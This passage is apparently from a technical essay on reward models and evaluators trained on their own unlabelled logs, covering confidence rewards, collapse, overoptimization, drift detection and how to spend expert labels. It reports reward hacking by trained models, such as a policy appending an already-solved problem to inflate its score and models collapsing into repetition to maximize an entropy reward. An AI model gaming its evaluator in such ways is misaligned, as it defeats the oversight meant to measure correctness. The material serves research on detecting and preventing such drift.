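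Part of such a gain may come from putting answers in the required format, so the researchers trained another copy with a reward for correct format only. It reached 77.4 per cent on MATH500 and 15.6 per cent on AIME. On these tests, the gain from the entropy reward clearly went beyond formatting.

In most of the experiments, however, the model was trained and tested on the same problems, though it did not see their answers during training. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with separate training and test sets. On GSM8K, the format reward did slightly better than the entropy reward for three of the six models. Several models already scored close to the maximum, so the comparison is not very sensitive. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, improved from 38.1 to 49.2 per cent with the entropy reward but only to 39.3 per cent with the format reward.

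*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports both gains and collapse. Its method, Intuitor, measures a model's confidence by how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems without answers raised its MATH500 score from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent when it was trained with the correct answers. On a programming benchmark neither version was trained for, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3 to 15.3, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5.

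When Zhao and colleagues replaced their measure with negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon produced a single repeated character for every prompt. A model that repeats itself can predict its next token with near certainty, so the reward was high. Qwen2.5-3B did not collapse at once. Its accuracy reached about the same peak with either reward, but over two passes through the data it then declined steadily under the entropy reward and held under Intuitor.

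The reports of success and of collapse are compatible. Prabhudesai and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, while the model that collapsed was untuned and already tended to repeat itself. Prabhudesai's group also trained on small sets of problems, including 30 from the AIME competition and 83 from the AMC. Newer work suggests that the size of the set matters a great deal.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of this kind on about 17,000 mathematics problems, mostly with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One of the five rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. Training with it at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team tuned four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually degraded.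 Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Both entropy rewards led to repetition. Models trained with majority voting or Intuitor's measure degraded more slowly and did not collapse within the first pass. Intuitor's good result may therefore be partly due to its short run. That run made two passes over 7,500 problems, or 15,000 problem attempts, compared with about 68,000 in the longest run here.

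He, Zuo and colleagues explain the pattern with the tilting formula for a pass-or-fail reward, in which the majority answer passes. When R/β = 1, for example, the probability of a majority answer rises from 40 per cent to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent over three ideal updates. The result is the same whether or not the answer is right. They prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same and that each real update raises its probability.

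They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer switched between right and wrong. This fits the toy model, where the same logs and labels strengthen whatever verdict the evaluator started with.

Two of their results fit this account less well. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. And when the model trained on 32 problems and the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of them, it still improved on other problems. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and they measured a smaller KL divergence from the starting model for smaller sets. A wrong pseudo-label therefore need not make the model worse overall.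 But a company that trains on a million logs uses far more data than the small sets for which they found this protection.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that optimization can make confidence rewards "increasingly detached from correctness".

### Frozen and moving evaluators

One result appears to favour updating an evaluator without labels. Zhao and colleagues usually let the model that measures confidence change along with the policy, and they compared this with using a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates with the frozen copy, the policy began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the evaluator changed with the policy.

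So freezing an evaluator does not make it safe. A fixed evaluator keeps making the same mistakes, which the policy can find, and the company would face this problem even if it never trained on its logs. It is unclear why the version that changed during training resisted the exploit. The exploit may have stopped earning reward as the model changed, or the policy may not have discovered it in time. Even if an evaluator avoids one exploit, its scores can stop tracking correctness over a longer run, as happened with the other confidence rewards.

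The penalty for moving away from the starting model also mattered, though only some tests showed it. Without the penalty, Intuitor's score on MATH500 fell from 61.2 to 59.8, while its programming score fell from 15.3 to 8.1, below the original model's 9.3. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have seen little reason to keep the penalty. The company's old expert labels could mislead it in the same way.

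A model can also judge its own work without relying on its confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues trained models on puzzles whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model wrote an expression, then checked it in a separate step, and the result of the check was the reward. Around step 200 the checks became less accurate as the policy exploited them, but accuracy recovered and the true success rate kept rising. The untuned model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tried. Checking such an expression is also much easier than finding one, whereas judging an answer to an open question may be nearly as hard as writing it.

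### New labels and reweighted old ones

If missing labels cause the drift, new labels on current outputs should reduce it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines this case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model learned from human preferences. In the iterated version, each round collects preferences on the latest policy's outputs and retrains the reward model. A simulated gold evaluator replaced the human judges, so the experimenters could always measure the true score.

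Overoptimization, where the learned reward rises while the true score falls, shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. We would expect this if labels on current outputs correct the errors that the policy has just found. The experiment does not isolate the effect of unlabelled data, because the reward model did not train on pseudo-labels. It did not include the relevant comparison, in which the gold evaluator labels only the first round and the reward model labels the rest.

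In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting new labels. They reuse the old labels but give more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. They report a more accurate reward model and a better final policy. The method uses unlabelled outputs only to decide where the reward model needs to be accurate, which is legitimate even when Seeger's argument applies.

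How far reweighting can go depends on how far the policy has moved. In the toy model with the logit reward, weights proportional to exp(z/β) reduce n old labels to an effective sample of about

n · e^(−1/β²).

At β = 1, the company's 500 labels have an effective sample size of about 184 after reweighting. At β = 0.5 it falls to about 9, and at β = 1/3 the formula gives less than one, which means a single label would have nearly all the weight. Reweighting can therefore correct only a moderate shift.

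### Predictions without a test

None of these experiments keeps a fixed set of expert labels while repeatedly retraining a separate evaluator on the outputs of a policy optimized against that evaluator. SURF comes closest, and it reports gains. Its results show that pseudo-labels from an agent's own behaviour do not always corrupt a reward model. They are consistent with such pseudo-labels being safe as long as new trusted labels are added as the agent's behaviour changes.

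The prediction about rising confidence has the most support of those at the end of the last section. Models trained on their own certainty became more certain of both right and wrong answers. This support is indirect because training in these systems changes the policy to increase the reward, whereas the prediction concerns a separate evaluator that also trains on logs.

The evidence that feedback increases drift is only circumstantial. Reward models improved over three rounds on fixed pairs, while confidence rewards collapsed in longer runs where the data changed. But these systems also differ in almost every other way, including whether they used labels, so comparing them cannot show that feedback caused the different outcomes.

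None of these studies removed the labels nearest the boundary or measured how the width of the resulting gap affected the evaluator, so the toy model's most distinctive prediction remains untested. The predicted alternation between leniency and strictness and the predicted difference between the effects of entropy minimization and high-confidence pseudo-labels on packed outputs are also untested. SURF's poor result at a cut-off of 0.95 is consistent with the claim that high cut-offs limit drift, but ordinary labelling errors would explain it equally well.

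A modified SURF experiment could test several of them with little effort. The experimenters would stop the teacher halfway through training and let the reward model keep learning from pseudo-labels. A control run would freeze the reward model at the same point, to separate drift from the ordinary exploitation of a fixed evaluator. Because the teacher is a program, the experimenters could still measure the true reward after the teacher stopped supplying labels. To test for leniency, they would have to replace the pairwise reward model with a classifier that judges whether a single attempt succeeded, because only that kind of evaluator has a threshold that can move.

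## Detecting the drift and spending expert labels against it

A company that already runs such a loop needs a way to notice drift. It can track several quantities without consulting an expert and use them to help judge when labels are worth buying, but it can't tell from them whether the policy's new answers are good.

### Counting the logs near the boundary

Margin density is the share of examples that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, use it as an alarm. For a classifier that outputs a probability of acceptance q, an example normally counts as uncertain if

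|q − (1 − q)| ≤ 0.5,

which means that q lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The company's evaluator gives such probabilities to answers with logits within 1.1 of zero, so margin density is almost the same as the share of logs within one logit of the boundary. In the toy model, training with a pass-or-fail reward at R/β = 10 raises that share from 2.3 to 95 per cent.

The detector keeps a running average of the margin density and compares it with the value expected from cross-validation on the training data. If the two differ by more than about two standard deviations in either direction, experts label the next batch of examples. The classifier retrains only if those labels confirm that its accuracy has fallen.

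Sethi and Kantardzic tested the detector on six datasets by shuffling some of the features of one class halfway through the data. Shuffling the most informative quarter of the features lowered accuracy, and margin density revealed the change every time, with one false alarm. Shuffling the least informative quarter barely changed accuracy and triggered no alarm. A detector that compared the raw features and ignored the classifier raised at least one false alarm on each of the six datasets. On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, the margin-density method came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of constant labelling, using about a ninth of the labels. The method is still a standard comparison. In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), it did not differ significantly from the best detector on one of three error measures.

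Margin density misses changes far from the boundary. In one synthetic test, a shift in all the features at once raised a classifier's error rate by 50 percentage points, while its margin density fell by only 5. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice, but optimization could make them common, because rewarding the logit moves every answer towards high logits. In the toy model at β = 1/6, the average logit is +3 and the share of answers within one logit of the boundary is 2.3 per cent, the same as before training. A company that measured this share only before and after training would see no change, although it reaches 68 per cent in between.

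The method also needs a classifier that spreads its weight over many features, so that a change in some of them makes its predictions less certain. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a logistic regression with few features, the method detected no drift on the phishing data. An evaluator that relies heavily on one feature, such as length, may likewise stay confident while a policy exploits that feature.

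### Why the monitor needs a frozen copy

Retraining the evaluator can change the margin density even if the logs stay the same. In the earlier example with labels at ±4 and logs at x = 1, one update moves the threshold from 0 to −2.10. This raises the logs' logit from 1 to 3.10, so the margin density falls from 100 per cent to zero and the packing seems to have disappeared. A steeper slope also lowers the margin density.

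If the policy follows the threshold, the live evaluator gives a different false reading. Each new set of logs lies one logit past the current threshold, so the margin density stays at 100 per cent while the threshold drifts to −2.60. A frozen copy of the original evaluator would show the answers moving from a logit of 1 to −1.6, where it rejects them. The company should therefore record the frozen copy's decisions as well as its margin density, and watch for answers that only the live evaluator accepts.

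Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, measured a similar effect in monitors that add up a classifier's errors and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. On simulated financial data, the monitor detected none of 1,080 changes when the classifier was a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that adapted to new data as it arrived. It detected 913 when the forest had no mechanism for adapting to drift. Adaptation removed the errors before enough accumulated to trigger the alarm, so large changes could be harder to detect than moderate ones. In another test, a monitor detected about 92 per cent of changes that raised the error rate by 33 points but only 4 per cent of those that raised it by 50.

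The adaptive forest that Minato and colleagues tested learned from true labels, and its errors disappeared because it had corrected them. The company's evaluator learns from its own logs and can remove the evidence of its errors without correcting them. Minato and colleagues also found that giving up adaptation lowered accuracy by about 24 points after a severe change. The company can avoid this loss by using the frozen copy only for monitoring. The choice of monitor also matters, since one that compared averages over a sliding window detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes even with the adaptive forest.

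The company can measure evaluator drift directly by running each new evaluator on a fixed set of the reference policy's answers. In the toy model, the original evaluator accepts 0.13 per cent of them. After the threshold moves to −2.10, the evaluator accepts 18 per cent, although no expert has provided new evidence. The increase would be a correction if the experts' boundary were at −2 and an error if it were at 0.

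### Distance from the reference policy

The KL divergence from the reference policy reveals some changes that margin density misses. At β = 1/6, the margin density has returned to its original value, but the divergence is 18. Miao and colleagues propose their outlier measure for similar uses, including deciding when to stop training.

Overoptimization sets in as the policy moves away from the outputs that the reward model learned from, which is why distance matters. Ackermann and colleagues explain why more labels on those reference outputs may not prevent it. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the reference outputs is generally not the one that best fits the new outputs, even with unlimited data.

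A policy that learns to answer well also moves away from its starting point, so a large distance does not mean that the new answers are bad. Distance can also stay constant while the evaluator drifts. If the company freezes the policy and keeps training the evaluator on the same logs, the policy's divergence from the reference stays fixed as the threshold falls to −2.10. Methods that look for new clusters also work poorly in many dimensions and miss any drift that creates no new cluster or region, as Sethi and Kantardzic point out.

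### Separating the policy's response from other drift

Logs can change for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, such as customers starting to ask different questions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a test for drift caused by a classifier's own predictions.

The test replaces the classifier's predictions, for some or all incoming cases, with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of a feature into bands and alternates between predicting 1 and 0 from one band to the next. After a set number of cases, such as 1,000, it swaps the 1s and 0s. If a favourable prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, each band should fill up while it receives that prediction and stop growing after the swap. Drift from other causes should not follow the swaps.

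For each period between swaps, the test calculates how the densities of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed between the first 100 cases and the last 100. After many periods, it uses a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, to check whether the changes differ between the two groups.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Detection improved with stronger feedback and longer periods. When there was no feedback, the test still reported feedback in up to 20 per cent of runs, despite a significance level of 1 per cent. Sudden changes from other causes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. The test also worked well on real drinking-water and loan data to which they had added artificial feedback. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class.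 The researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback.

The test requires labels to determine which predictions were correct. With the default settings, it compares 200 cases in each of 100 periods, which takes 20,000 labels, or 40 times as many as the company has. The company might manage without labels, because it knows that its policy always optimizes for acceptance. It could check whether answers increase in the bands it currently accepts, but nobody appears to have tested this version.

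Using deliberately wrong predictions would also require the company to reward some bad answers, so it should train a disposable copy of the policy for the test. It should also run the test early. When a fixed threshold classifier handled a quarter of the simulated cases, the detection rate fell from 100 to 58 per cent, and when it handled half, to 4 per cent. The classifier had already pushed the stream into a stable state, so there was little further change to detect. Logs from a fully trained policy may look just as stable.

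A company that still has its reference policy can use a simpler control by running that policy on the current questions. Any systematic difference between these answers and that policy's answers to earlier questions comes from the questions. The remaining difference, between the reference policy's and the current policy's answers to the current questions, comes from training.

### Where to spend 500 new labels

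The company should regularly buy expert labels on current outputs, even when no alarm sounds, because none of these measurements can locate the experts' boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a spam filter that treats disagreement among several classifiers as a sign of drift. It still checks labelled messages periodically, because one change might cause most of the classifiers to make the same mistake.

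Suppose the company can afford 500 new labels. If it draws the answers uniformly at random from the current logs, it gets an unbiased estimate of how often the evaluator is wrong. For a true error rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. A uniform sample also finds large clusters reliably. The chance of missing a cluster that holds a share s of the logs is

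(1 − s)^500,

which is about 0.00004 for a cluster with 2 per cent of the logs. For a cluster with 0.1 per cent, it is 0.61. Carlini's experiments suggest that even a share this small can matter. The company would need about 3,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of drawing even one answer from it.

Sampling near the boundary constrains the threshold more, since nearby labels add the most curvature to the loss. But it misses the evaluator's confident mistakes. With the logit reward at β = 0.2, 84 per cent of the logs lie more than one logit from the boundary, and a group of bad answers with logits around 6 would never enter the sample.

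With the pass-or-fail reward, 95 per cent of the logged answers lie within one logit of the boundary, almost all on the accepted side, so sampling near the boundary differs little from uniform sampling. Only about 700 in a million lie within one logit below the boundary, and a uniform sample of 500 has a 70 per cent chance of containing none of them. Locating the experts' boundary may require labels on both sides, so the company should deliberately sample some of these rejected answers.

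The company could instead group the logs into 25 clusters and label 20 answers from each. A cluster with 0.1 per cent of the logs then gets 20 labels instead of the half a label it would get on average from uniform sampling. If experts find no failures among n randomly chosen answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on the cluster's failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If experts label 20 answers from a cluster and find no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 14 per cent, so the cluster could still contain many failures. For 95 per cent confidence in all 25 clusters' bounds at once, each bound rises to about 27 per cent. Reducing the bound for a single cluster to 1 per cent would take 299 labels without a failure.

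Labelling equal numbers of answers per cluster also makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. If one cluster holds 60 per cent of the logs, the estimate depends largely on its 20 labels, and the margin of error grows from 2.6 to about 8 points. The company must weight each cluster by its share of the logs. Poor clustering makes this sampling less efficient but does not bias the weighted estimate, because experts judge random answers from every cluster. Pseudo-labelling is much more sensitive to poor clustering, since a badly drawn cluster can give thousands of answers the wrong label.

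A reasonable plan would combine the designs. The company could spend 125 labels on five answers from each of the 25 clusters. In a cluster where experts accept 60 per cent of the answers, five verdicts would include both acceptances and rejections 91 per cent of the time, so this step would find most of the evenly mixed clusters. Another 175 labels could go to those clusters and to answers on both sides of the boundary. The last 200 should go to a uniform sample of all current logs.

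### Changing how the evaluator trains

The 200 uniformly chosen labels are most useful as an audit sample kept out of training. The earlier evaluator that wrongly accepted a group with 60 per cent of the logs made only about five errors on the 500 old labels, but it would make about 120 on 200 current answers. An audit detects errors but does not correct them, and the company gives up 200 labels that it could have used for training. It also needs a new sample after each round, because the policy's outputs change. The audit will probably miss rare failures, because a cluster with 0.1 per cent of the logs has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing among the 200 labels.

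The company should choose λ, the weight of the logs, with fresh labels that are not in the audit sample. If it tried many values of λ on the audit sample and kept the best, the audit would make the evaluator look better than it is. It should compare the average loss as well as the error rate. Suppose experts reject the answers at x = 1 in the example with labels at ±4. The evaluator accepts these answers at both λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, so its error rate on them is 100 per cent either way. But the loss rises from 1.31 at λ = 0 to 3.14 at λ = 0.5, so the logs have made the mistake worse.

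Expert labels should go to the answers on which evaluators trained with two values of λ give different verdicts. If those answers make up 5 per cent of the logs, only about 10 of 200 uniformly chosen labels would help choose between the two values. Fifty labels drawn only from the disagreements would give a much clearer result. No choice of λ helps if every value gives a bad evaluator, as in the example above, where the company has to train on the new labels. A small λ also helps little over many rounds if the label-free region is wide, as in the earlier loop with labels at ±10.

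A stricter rule is to apply the unlabelled loss only to the reference policy's outputs. This breaks the feedback loop, because these outputs do not depend on the evaluator, and the cluster assumption is more plausible for them. But they can still push the threshold in the wrong direction. In the toy model with labels at ±4, a slope of 1 and λ = 0.5, they raise it to about 1.4, because nearly all of them lie far below zero. The evaluator then gives answers at x = 1 an acceptance probability of 0.40 and rejects them, even if they are good. The threshold would at least stay near 1.4 in later rounds.

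This rule also means that the evaluator learns nothing from the answers it now has to judge. Ackermann and colleagues compared their reweighting of old labels with Reward Learning on Policy, a method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs, using pseudo-labels or unsupervised representation learning. Reweighting led to better policies on a summarization task and a chatbot task. This result mildly supports caution about training on current outputs, but does not show that the pseudo-labels themselves did harm.

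If the company does use pseudo-labels from current outputs, it can cap the number from each cluster. If the answers with the stock phrase form one cluster, a cap of 1,000 would cut their pseudo-labels from 570,000 to 1,000, which would still outnumber the five expert labels by 200 to 1. If the clustering algorithm split those answers into 100 clusters, the cap would allow 100,000.

A better cap might be ten pseudo-labels for each expert label in the cluster. The phrase group would then get 50 pseudo-labels however the algorithm split it, and a cluster without expert labels would get none. Large clusters of good answers would also contribute less, however. A cap limits a cluster's weight but does not correct its label, so 50 wrong pseudo-labels would still make the evaluator less accurate.

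The evaluator could also abstain when an answer is too far from every expert label, rather than extend its verdicts into regions without labels. If abstentions earn no reward, the policy has little reason to move into those regions, but good answers of a new kind are also discouraged unless experts review some of them. In the toy model with labels only at ±4, a distance limit of two units would make the evaluator abstain on nearly all the packed answers, so it would hardly be usable until experts had labelled some of them.

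Abstention depends on a good measure of distance. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, almost every answer may be far from every labelled answer, or two answers that experts would judge differently may be close together. The edge of the permitted region also becomes a new threshold for the policy to meet. Its answers could concentrate just inside that edge, and the company would then have to use its next labels there.
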